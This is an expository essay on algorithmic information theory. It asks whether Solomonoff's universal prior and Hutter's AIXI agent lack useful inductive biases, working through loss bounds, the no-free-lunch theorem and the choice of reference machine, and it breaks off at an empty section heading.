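# Does the universal prior over programs miss the biases that make intelligence work?

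## The universal prior, AIXI and the objection

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and combines their predictions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added a rule for choosing actions to create AIXI, an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment while collecting as much reward as it can. No computer can carry out either one exactly, but theorists use them as ideals to compare practical systems against.

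Critics think that people, animals and successful machines learn quickly because they already expect certain kinds of structure in the world, and that a prior spread over all programs has no such expectations. A prior is the set of probabilities a learner has before seeing any data. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what "spread over all programs" means.

### Why a learner needs a bias

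Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle in which someone is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Two people can make different guesses that both fit this evidence. One might guess "3,4 -> 5", reading the characters as numbers in order. The other might guess "3,4 -> 3", thinking that strings are more likely to be valid if they share characters with the example.

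No learner can do without a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they are split evenly among the nineteen possible values for 0. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally probable therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19. It has learned nothing about the numbers it has not seen, and more observations would not change that.

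Experience with earlier problems does not avoid this problem, because working out which bias tends to succeed is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the usual conclusion that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. So Solomonoff induction must have a bias too, if it learns anything.

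### A machine fed with coin flips

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate all the others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a machine as universal if, for every Turing machine T, there is a string of bits p such that the machine, given p followed by any input x, produces what T would have produced from x alone. The prefix p works like an interpreter for another programming language. Many different universal machines exist. The one a theorist chooses for measuring program length is called the reference machine, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language.

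Solomonoff induction uses a universal machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, never erasing what it has written. If each input bit is set by a fair coin flip, most input makes the machine do nothing useful, but occasionally the flips produce a working program. A particular 3-bit program turns up with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, and a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1024. In general, a program of *n* bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ.

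The universal prior, written M, is the probability that this machine prints given data when its input is random. For a string of data x,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the star means that the output begins with x and may continue. The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those that would no longer print x if any bits were cut from their end. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly with useless bits added to the end.

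Short programs dominate the sum, since each extra bit halves a program's contribution. This ties M to another quantity, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain K with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One is all 9s and has low complexity, because a single line of code with a loop will print it. The other is random and has high complexity, because the shortest program for it has to contain the number more or less in full. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), M(x) is roughly 2 to the power −K(x), with an error in the exponent that grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of x.

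Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. The probability that the next bit is b, given data x, is M(xb)/M(x), where xb means x with b added at the end. Solomonoff induction consists only of conditioning the universal prior on the data observed so far.

Suppose only two minimal programs reproduce the data so far, one of 3 bits that will print 0 next and one of 10 bits that will print 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024, so the predicted probability of 0 is 128/129, a little over 99 per cent. If a 1 arrives instead, that single observation eliminates the short program and leaves the long one with all the probability, despite its seven-bit disadvantage.

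### What "uniform" means here

An exercise in Grigoryan's April 2026 lecture chapter, *AIXI and universal intelligence*, refers to "the uniform prior over programs". The phrase is fairly standard but easy to misread.

Each input bit is a fair coin flip, so all inputs of the same length are equally probable, but the hypotheses are not. A 10-bit program matches exactly one of the 1024 possible ten-bit inputs, while a 3-bit program forms the start of 128 of them, because the machine ignores the other seven bits. The 3-bit program's share is therefore 128/1024, which is the 1/8 from before. Rathmanner and Hutter emphasize this padding argument, which shows how complete indifference between inputs turns into a strong preference for explanations with short programs.

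A uniform prior over hypotheses would be useless. Over an infinite list of hypotheses it cannot exist, because equal shares of one unit of probability would each have to be zero. Over a finite list of all possible functions, it leaves the learner that Ebtekar and colleagues describe stuck at a probability of 1/19 for each answer. The universal prior instead gives more weight to shorter programs. In any ordinary programming language, "return the input" is a shorter program than "return x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping the remainder after division by 19", which also fits the three observations in their puzzle but turns 0 into 9. Nearly all of the other 19¹⁶ candidates have no description much shorter than a table of their values, so the answer 0 gets most of the weight.

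A second way to write the universal prior makes the unequal weights explicit. It replaces random programs with a sum of the predictions of every probabilistic model ν that a machine can approximate from below, each weighted by 2 to the power −K(ν). *A Philosophical Treatise* and, more recently, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) both give this version, which agrees with M up to a constant factor.

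Sterkenburg thinks people attach too much importance to the fair coin. The machines would still generate the same family of universal priors if almost any other computable source of random bits replaced it. He attributes the priors' power to dominance, which means that the universal prior gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable predictor gives it. If he is right, the uniformity of the input gives very little reason to favour or reject the prior. The method still has an inductive bias towards simplicity, meaning that it favours sequences with short descriptions in the reference machine's language.

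### AIXI's rule for acting

Prediction alone earns no reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that deals with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to some last cycle m. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb. The environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a number rₖ, the reward. Rewards may be rare. In chess the agent might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. AIXI picks its action by this rule:

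$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment: it takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights 2 to the power −ℓ(q) of all programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. This sum is the universal prior extended to include actions. Everything before cycle k has already happened, so AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict the agent's history, which contribute nothing to the sum.

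The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last. The remaining sums average that total over what the environment might do, and each "max" stands for the agent taking the best available action at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent chooses its action in cycle k+1 after seeing the outcome of cycle k, and can adapt to it, but before seeing anything later. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it faces an opponent instead of an uncertain environment. The "arg max" selects the first action of the best plan. The weights in the formula do not add up to 1, but this does not matter because dividing them all by the weight of the history so far would not change the ranking of actions.

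The candidates are deterministic programs, but a mixture of them can represent a noisy environment. Similarly, uncertainty about a coin flip can be represented as a mixture of worlds where the coin lands heads and worlds where it lands tails.

The rule contains nothing about objects, space, causes or grammar. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. He imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, which would run its battery flat without a teacher in its early days. He places it at the extreme end of a scale that also includes the higher animals, whose young have too few innate skills to survive alone and make up for it by learning. A critic can use the same example to argue against AIXI.

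### The objection and its rival

Grigoryan writes that because the universal prior is uncomputable, real intelligence has to exploit the structure of its domain. He names three kinds of structure, which are compositionality, causal regularities and physical priors, and says AIXI "discards" them "by ranging over all programs". On this reading, AIXI is the wrong abstraction for studying intelligence.

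Compositional structure consists of reusable parts that combine by rules. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Causal structure involves more than which events occur together. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, and a learner who expects causes will look for that difference. Physical expectations include expecting a ball to still exist after it rolls behind a sofa. Griffiths and colleagues report that babies seem to have biases toward tracking objects and inferring causes.

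Such biases appear to greatly reduce the data a learner needs. People learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Griffiths and colleagues, who cite this estimate, treat the gap as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases. A theory of ideal learning that did not address a difference of four or more orders of magnitude would be incomplete. But the comparison alone does not show that the universal prior is flawed, because it is between two kinds of real learner, and neither runs Solomonoff induction.

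Grigoryan also considers a rival view and finds merit in both. In this view, AIXI is a theoretical upper bound. It defines "optimal", and practical systems approach it using particular biases and computational tricks. A critic who points to those tricks is therefore describing the approximations and has not challenged the ideal.

AIXI is an upper bound in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Grigoryan makes the stronger claim that AIXI's regret per step (its shortfall against the best possible behaviour) approaches zero in every computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this is false, because an agent that acts on a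 universal prior may explore too little, and AIXI can keep the bias of its prior forever.

A pure predictor sees the next bit whatever its prior, so the data will eventually correct a poor one, but an agent chooses which data it sees. If it starts out convinced that opening a door brings disaster, it may never open the door and never find out. The upper bound therefore depends on the agent's prior, and someone can accept the theorem while doubting that prior. Genewein and colleagues, Hutter among them, acknowledge this doubt. They write that one may criticise the theory because average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. The Legg-Hutter measure of agents' intelligence is defined by the same average, so the criticism applies to it too.

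### The step to test

The weak point in Grigoryan's sentence is the word "discards". A prior discards a hypothesis by giving it probability zero, and the universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero. One can write a program that generates sentences from a grammar, data from a causal model with its probabilities filled in, or the motion of colliding balls. The universal prior sums over all programs, so it includes these structured ones. Rathmanner and Hutter present the prior as a way of honouring Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the observations.

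Taken literally, then, the objection fails. It has two better versions, and Grigoryan's sentence runs them together.

One version of the objection is that the universal prior includes structured programs but may give them very little probability, because they may be long. In a world of objects and causes, a learner whose prior favoured such structure would start some number of bits ahead and stay ahead until the data made up the difference. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, concede that the "constants" in its guarantees become large when the competitor is a specialised method with background information. A faster computer would not remove this disadvantage, because it comes from the probabilities the prior assigns at the start.

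The other version of the objection is about using the prior in practice. Even if the structured programs have plenty of weight, nobody can evaluate an infinite sum over programs, some of which never finish running. Every real learner has to leave most of them out, and its choice of what to leave out is a bias that the theory did not supply. Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate the universal ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Grigoryan's premise about uncomputability supports the claim that real learners need structural biases, but not the claim that the prior lacks them.

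Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection about weight by saying that knowledge the prior lacks can be added. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to do this. One is to put the background knowledge before the data, as though the learner had already observed it. The other is to give it to the reference machine as extra input, which shortens every hypothesis that uses it. Either way, the missing bias becomes information that can be measured in bits.

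The first thing to check is the size of that deficit, because a few hundred bits and a few billion would support different conclusions. The reference machine comes next, since every length in the argument depends on it and a convenient choice could hide or inflate the deficit. After that, composition, causation and physics can be taken one at a time to see how much the prior already favours each. The computation required is a separate problem, because it would remain even if the prior's weights were perfect. It is fair to compare the prior with the expectations of infants and animals and with the biases of neural networks only after these steps. The last step is to consider AIXI separately as a definition of intelligence, an upper bound and a guide to building machines, since an objection that defeats it in one role may not defeat it in another.

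## How many bits a missing bias costs

A learner whose prior already favors the right structure has an advantage over the universal prior, measured in bits. A standard theorem bounds this advantage, and we can compare the bound with the amount of data available.

The theorem treats the biased learner as a predictor, B, which is a rule that gives a probability for the next symbol after any sequence of earlier symbols. B could be a program that processes video and assigns a high probability to a hidden ball reappearing, or one that assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences. It may also learn as it goes. The theorem requires only that a computer could calculate B's probabilities.

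Log loss measures how well a predictor does, in bits of surprise. If a predictor gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 to the three symbols that arrive, it loses 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits, and the probability it gave to the whole string is 1/16, or 2⁻⁴. In general, the total log loss on a string x is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to x. We can therefore compare Solomonoff induction with B over a whole stream of data just by comparing M(x) with B(x).

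### Dominance and the loss bound

Let K(B) be the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine behave like B, turning further random bits into data with B's probabilities. Coin flips on the input tape have a chance of 2 to the power −K(B) of spelling out this program. Once they have done so, the machine prints x with probability B(x). M(x) is the chance of printing x by any route, so it is at least as large as the chance of printing it by this one:

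$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(B)}\,B(x)$$

This is dominance. It also follows from the version of the prior that sums over models, because B is one of the models and dropping the others can only make the sum smaller. (The two versions agree up to a constant factor, so the bounds below may be off by a fixed number of bits.) Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 B(x) + K(B)$$

Solomonoff induction loses at most K(B) bits more than B in total, however long the data runs. Sterkenburg proves the general form of this result in one line and points out that it holds for every sequence. The bound therefore holds even when B predicts badly, in which case B's own loss is large and the bound is easy to meet.

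K(B) also leaves out anything B has to learn from the data. If B is biased toward data with a grammar but has to learn the vocabulary, B's loss already includes the bits needed to learn it. K(B) covers only that bias and the procedure for learning the rest.

When the data contains no randomness and B predicts it perfectly, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Solomonoff induction loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K(B) times. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this limit tight in a sense. A binary observation can reveal at most one bit about the environment, so no predictor could do better in the worst case.

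The bound has three limitations. K(B) depends on the reference machine, the bound does not include the time needed to search through programs, and it does not apply to agents whose actions determine what they see.

### A 10,000-bit bias

Suppose B takes 10,000 bits to describe, about as much as 1,250 characters of program text. On a stream of a million bits, Solomonoff induction loses at most 10,000 bits more than B, or 0.01 bit per symbol on average. This disadvantage is slight compared with the 1 bit per symbol lost by a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

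On a 200-bit task, the same bound allows 50 extra bits of loss per symbol, which makes it useless, since the coin-tosser loses only one bit per symbol. The bound would still hold if B predicted all 200 bits perfectly and Solomonoff induction did no better than chance. Solomonoff induction can't do much worse than chance, though, because coin-tossing is a predictor with a very short program. Dominance therefore limits Solomonoff induction's total loss to 200 bits plus a small constant.

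The more the bias improves prediction, the less data it takes to make up for its absence. Suppose the best simple predictor without the bias has an average log loss of 0.5 bits per symbol, and B has 0.3. Each symbol then shifts the odds towards B by 0.2 bits on average, so a 10,000-bit disadvantage disappears after about 50,000 symbols.

People often confuse the total loss with the loss per symbol. A critic who says that the universal prior may lose 10,000 bits and a defender who says that its extra loss per symbol goes to zero are both right, and may be describing the same case. The prior never recovers the lost bits, but their average per symbol shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

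Solomonoff induction eventually catches up with any computable predictor, even one whose shortest program is ten billion bits long. This long-run result is also often misread as a guarantee about small amounts of data. In the puzzle where people see "1,2 -> 3" and guess "3,4 -> 5", the example is eight characters long, or 64 bits in a standard encoding. Unless the bias behind the guess takes fewer than 64 bits to describe, the theorem gives no reason to expect the universal prior to make the same guess.

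Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a limit on the total number of errors does not determine when they happen, so the bound does not imply that the losses come early. Chernov and colleagues analyse a sequence of some number of 0s followed by 1s forever. If the change comes after about a million 0s, at a position with no short description, the universal prior gives the first 1 a probability of roughly one in a million or less. It loses around 20 bits on that one symbol, after predicting the 0s almost perfectly.

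### Why the bound is not an estimate

The proof of dominance keeps one term of an infinite sum and drops the rest. Some of the dropped programs may predict the data just as well as B. If B contains a complete simulation of mechanics and the data records a single falling ball, a short program with the formula for constant acceleration would do nearly as well. The number of extra bits Solomonoff induction needs would then depend on the length of that short program instead of the length of B.

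The bound can also greatly overestimate the number of mistakes. Chernov and colleagues imagine a stream in which every symbol is the same 512 × 512-pixel picture with 24-bit colour. If the picture has no pattern, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, so the standard bound allows about 6.3 million errors. But any reasonable predictor will expect the picture again after seeing it a few times, and a finer bound shows that the universal prior makes only a constant number of errors, however complex the picture is. Nearly all of the 6.3 million bits of log loss come from the first picture, which no predictor could have predicted without already having it.

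No general method can calculate K(B), but one can write a program for B and measure its length. The bound still holds with that length in place of K(B), since a longer program only makes it looser.

This makes the bound more useful to defenders of the universal prior than to critics. If someone writes a short program for a bias, they have shown that a learner without the bias needs little extra data. If the shortest program anyone can find is long, the learner may need much more data, but the critic still has to show that no shorter program would predict the data as well.

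### How earlier data reduces the cost

So far the learner has started with no data, which is rarely true of a real learner facing a new task. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, suggests that a person's subjective prior can be seen as an objective prior updated on everything the person has experienced. On this view, a learner that started with the universal prior may already have learned a useful bias from earlier experience.

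Chernov and colleagues work out what remains to be paid after the learner has seen some data x. On any further data y, Solomonoff induction loses at most

$$K(B\mid x) + K(\ell(x)) + \text{constant}$$

bits more than B. Here K(B | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces B when given x, and ℓ(x) is the length of x. If the earlier data reveals the bias, K(B | x) is close to zero. The other term is at most about twice the base-2 logarithm of the length, which comes to 40 bits for a million bits of data. So if a learner meets the 200-bit task after a million bits that reveal the bias, the bound falls from 10,000 bits to about 40 plus the constant.

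The earlier data must contain the bias. A million bits of chess games would presumably reveal little about how hidden objects behave. A short program that extracts B from x might also take far too long to run.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) extends the idea to whole datasets. Ordinary Solomonoff induction predicts one ordered sequence, but a collection of documents often has no meaningful order. Joining the documents end to end creates an order, which the predictor will treat as part of the data. If the documents were sorted alphabetically, for example, it would learn the alphabetical order as well as the contents.

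Young's method starts with a hyperprior, which is a set of weights over universal machines. Each machine Uᵢ has its own universal prior, written P with the machine as a subscript, and the method predicts with a weighted average of them:

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x) = \sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x)$$

After seeing a dataset with items x₁, x₂ and so on, it multiplies the weight of each machine by the probabilities that the machine gave to the items:

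$$\text{new weight of } U_i = \text{old weight of } U_i \times P_{U_i}(x_1) \times P_{U_i}(x_2) \times \cdots$$

Every machine starts fresh on each item, so the order of the items doesn't matter. Suppose one machine's programming language has commands for objects and motion, and a typical scene takes 80 bits on that machine and 100 on a plainer one. If the hyperprior puts the first machine 1,000 bits behind, the two will be even after 50 scenes, and the first will be 1,000 bits ahead after 100.

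The same argument as before bounds the error. Suppose μ is the process that generated the dataset and the hyperprior gives its machine a weight of H(U_μ). Then one term of the sum guarantees that the method's extra log loss on the whole dataset is less than −log₂ H(U_μ). If that machine is not universal, its weight can be calculated from the length of a program that imitates it on a universal machine. The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the average extra loss per item goes to zero as the dataset grows.

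This helps with small tasks if there are many of them. Suppose a learner meets a million separate 200-bit tasks that all call for the same bias, and the hyperprior puts that bias at a 10,000-bit disadvantage. The extra loss over all the tasks is at most 10,000 bits, or an average of 0.01 bit per task. On the first task alone, the bound is still 10,000 bits, which is too large to guarantee anything useful about a 200-bit task.

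Young also proves that the hierarchical method uses exactly the same class of priors over individual sequences as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The easy half of the proof shows that every hierarchical prior is an ordinary universal prior. A hierarchical prior is a weighted sum of universal priors, each of which is a weighted sum of models, so multiplying the weights through gives a single weighted sum of models.

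For the other half, take any universal prior ξ. We want to write it as a mixture that gives some weight to every universal prior. Choose any mixture c that does this. Since ξ contains all the models, c is among them, and has some positive weight. Remove a smaller amount δ of that weight and rescale what is left to get ξ′. Every model still has positive weight in ξ′, so it is a universal prior too, and

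$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\,c$$

The right-hand side is a mixture of universal priors with some weight on each, as required. The proof shows that the mixture exists but doesn't always give a way to find it.

Training on a dataset therefore turns one universal prior into another. The trained learner predicts new sequences just as Solomonoff induction would on a different reference machine, whose language suits the data better. But the equality is between classes of priors, and two priors in the same class can make very different predictions. Young does not claim that the hierarchical method predicts individual sequences better than Solomonoff induction, and both are uncomputable. A learner with no earlier data still needs all the extra bits that the missing bias adds.

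### The no-free-lunch theorem

Dominance may seem implausible because the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, appears to rule out general-purpose learning. In the version that Lattimore and Hutter give, an algorithm sees the correct labels for some members of a finite set and has to guess the rest. If we average over every possible labelling of the set, counting each equally, every algorithm gets the same share of the unseen labels wrong, which is one half when there are two labels.

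*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Three days have eight possible histories, and there are 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. So a rule that expects the past to continue does no better, averaged over the eight histories, than a rule that expects the opposite.

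The proof relies on averaging uniformly over datasets. It is the same counting argument that gave each answer in the number puzzle a probability of 1/19. Equal weights also put almost all the probability on datasets without any pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use a count showing that fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas the real datasets they examined compress well.

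Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights of the uniform average with a normalised version of the universal prior, and prove that some algorithm then gets fewer than half of the unseen labels wrong on average. Suppose all the labels so far have been 1 and only a few remain. The labelling that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed level however large the set becomes. A labelling that switches to 0 at one of the few remaining places needs a program that specifies the place, so its probability shrinks towards zero as the set grows. An algorithm that guesses 1 for the remaining labels therefore does better than chance.

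Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how far below one half the error falls. They also give an example in which a preference for simplicity fails completely. The task is to label the sixteen four-bit strings by their first bit, and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is to label everything 0, which is wrong for all the other eight.

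Wolpert defended the uniform average. He accepted that real problems may not be uniformly distributed, but argued that as many non-uniform distributions favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so anyone who relies on a particular algorithm has to justify the distribution that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting all the distributions equally just makes the uniform assumption again, this time about distributions. They think Wolpert is the one who has to justify his assumption, because a uniform distribution over datasets amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

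A weaker result still holds without the uniform assumption. Any learning algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm has a restrictive bias in exactly this sense.

Solomonoff induction is no exception, as the 200-bit task shows. The probabilities of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings add up to at most 1, so at least one string has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ or less. Solomonoff induction loses at least 200 bits on that string, while a predictor with the string built in loses nothing. This is consistent with dominance, which implies that any program for this predictor must be about 200 bits or longer. The universal prior therefore always lacks some bias that would have helped, but it never loses more bits by lacking a bias than it takes to describe that bias.

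Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods do not work from data alone. Bayesian learning, for example, also takes a prior as input. We can prove that it does well relative to that prior, but such a proof need not show that the prior is good. Solomonoff induction uses the universal prior as this input. Its guarantee is unusually broad because it covers every computable predictor, but K(B) depends on the reference machine, and the theorem does not determine which machine to use.

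## Choosing the reference machine

A bias that takes 10,000 bits to describe on one reference machine may take a single bit on another, and the universal prior defined by the second machine already largely includes it. Theorists usually defend their choice of machine with a theorem that limits how much the choice can matter.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are universal machines, and that some string of c bits at the start of its input makes U behave exactly like V. Any program for V then becomes a program for U when we put the same c bits in front of it. So for every string x,

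$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

V can also imitate U, perhaps with a prefix of a different length, so the invariance theorem says that the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer prefix. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff published the basic ideas in a November 1960 report, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky drew attention to the theorem in April 1961.

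The argument that proved dominance gives a similar rule for the universal priors of the two machines:

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,M_V(x)$$

The ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to the same data stays within fixed limits, however long the data gets. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, show how strong this is by comparing a fair coin with a slightly unfair one. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to land heads 1,000 times in a row, and the ratio keeps growing with the run. *Law without law* (2017) describes how theorists use such limits to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

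Ignoring the choice of reference machine is reasonable for long streams of data. Simple machines can often simulate each other with a few hundred bits of input, but that is more than the data in a 200-bit task.

### A machine for every answer

The theorem compares two machines that we fix before looking at the string. If we fix the string first, we can choose machines that make its complexity differ between them by as much as we like.

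Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, illustrates this with a string s of a million coin flips. On an ordinary machine, which he calls U_nice, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is about 2 to the power −1,000,000. He then defines a machine U_bad that prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to U_nice. U_bad is also universal, because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit added at the front, but it gives s a probability of at least 1/2.

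The same trick works for a useful bias. Suppose a physics simulator is 10,000 bits long on a plain machine. We can build another machine that runs the simulator if its first bit is 0 and imitates the plain machine if its first bit is 1. The simulator's weight rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1/2, and every other program becomes one bit longer. On the new machine, Solomonoff induction's total log loss is never more than one bit above the simulator's, even on a 200-bit task.

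A machine can also have a bad bias. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers someone who has seen ten 0s and has to predict the next bit. In most programming languages, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever", which needs a counter. But a language could have the second pattern as a basic command. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it has already been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue, so every emerald seen so far is both green and grue.

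Suppose the gruesome machine has a one-bit code for ten 0s followed by 1s, and needs 20 bits for 0s forever. If no other programs matter, a predictor based on this machine will assign almost all its probability to a 1 after ten 0s. If another 0 arrives instead, the predictor incurs a log loss of about 19 bits and then predicts 0s, as it would with any other machine. The loss is limited, but nothing in the theory rules out choosing this machine.

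### Why the fair coin is not at fault

Almost any other computable source of random bits would produce the same family of universal priors as the fair coin, so a critic of "uniform" priors has little reason to blame the coin.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proves this for every source that is computable and continuous, which means that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. (A source that always produced 0s would fail this condition, and would also be useless, because the machine would only ever receive one input.) A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is allowed. Sterkenburg later combined this result with another, by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, in what he calls a representation theorem:

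$$\{\lambda_U\}_U = \{\mu_U\}_U = \{\xi_w\}_w$$

Three sets of priors are the same. The first contains the priors that we get by feeding fair coin flips, λ, to each universal machine U. The second contains those that we get by replacing the coin flips with some other permitted source, μ. The third contains all weighted sums of the models that a machine can approximate from below, with any computable positive weights w. The only further condition is that μ must give positive probability to every code with which a machine selects another machine to imitate.

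An unfair coin illustrates the result. A machine can read the flips in pairs, treat heads-tails as 0 and tails-heads as 1, and ignore pairs that match. The two mixed pairs are equally probable whatever the coin's bias, so the machine obtains fair bits and can use them as it would use fair flips. Sterkenburg's proof covers any permitted source. A universal machine starts by reading a code that selects a machine to imitate, and the probability of that code acts as a weight. Given a new source, he constructs new codes with the same total probabilities, adjusts the machines they select to keep the output probabilities the same, and checks that the result is still universal.

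Changing the coin while keeping the machine changes the prior, but the theorem means that we could always have got the new prior from a fair coin and a different machine. Sterkenburg concludes that the choice of uniform input is "only circumstantial", and that it cannot support the usual arguments for the prior from indifference or Occam's razor. If a universal prior gives too little weight to objects or grammar, the cause is the machine, or equivalently the weights w.

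The mathematics also does not pick out one best set of weights. Hutter argued that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal, essentially because they are never less than a fixed fraction of any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior can be rewritten with weights that have this property, so the property gives no reason to prefer one universal prior over another.

### Looking for a natural machine

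Using a very small machine would keep its designer from rigging the prior, because a short definition has no room for a million random bits or a hidden physics simulator. But the length of a definition, like the length of a program, depends on the language it is written in. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that nobody has found an agreed formal definition of a "natural" Turing machine, and they think the problem is equivalent to defining a natural way of encoding things.

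Müller tried to define naturalness without choosing a language. He noticed that U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single 1, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are simply the ones that other machines find hard to imitate. If so, a natural set of weights μ(U) over machines would give a string probability that depends on no particular machine:

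$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\,P_U(s)$$

P_U(s) is the probability that machine U outputs s on random input. Young's hierarchical method also averages over machines, but someone has to choose its initial weights. Müller hoped to derive such weights rather than choose them.

His method was a random walk through the universal computers. After a universal computer reads a bit, it behaves like a computer with that bit built in, which may be a different computer. For instance, after reading a 1, U_bad behaves like U_nice. The walk proceeds as we keep supplying random bits, allowing only those that lead to another universal computer. The fraction of time it spends at each computer in the long run could serve as that computer's weight.

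Unfortunately, Müller proved that these long-run fractions are all zero. His proof uses an endless series of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Computer Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into an ordinary universal computer if they are all 0s. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, and it shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has about a 29 per cent chance of never leaving.

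Some smaller collections of computers do have suitable long-run fractions. One example is a collection in which a particular string of input bits always resets the computer to the same starting machine, but someone has to choose the string and the machine.

Müller also found a more general obstacle. If a collection works, it will work just as well after its outputs are renamed by a computable rule that pairs each string with exactly one other, so neither version can be the natural one. His example is a box of gas described as a string of bits. We could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity we measure depends on this choice. Müller thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason.

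His proof rules out the random walk over all universal computers, but the wider conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. Swapping all the 0s and 1s takes only a few bits to describe, so it changes complexities by only a few bits. A renaming that changes a program's length by 10,000 bits must take roughly 10,000 bits to describe. The formats people would consider for a box of gas are therefore unlikely to give very different complexities. But we still need to choose a machine to measure how long a renaming's description is, so this does not define "natural".

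### Measuring programs by their physical size

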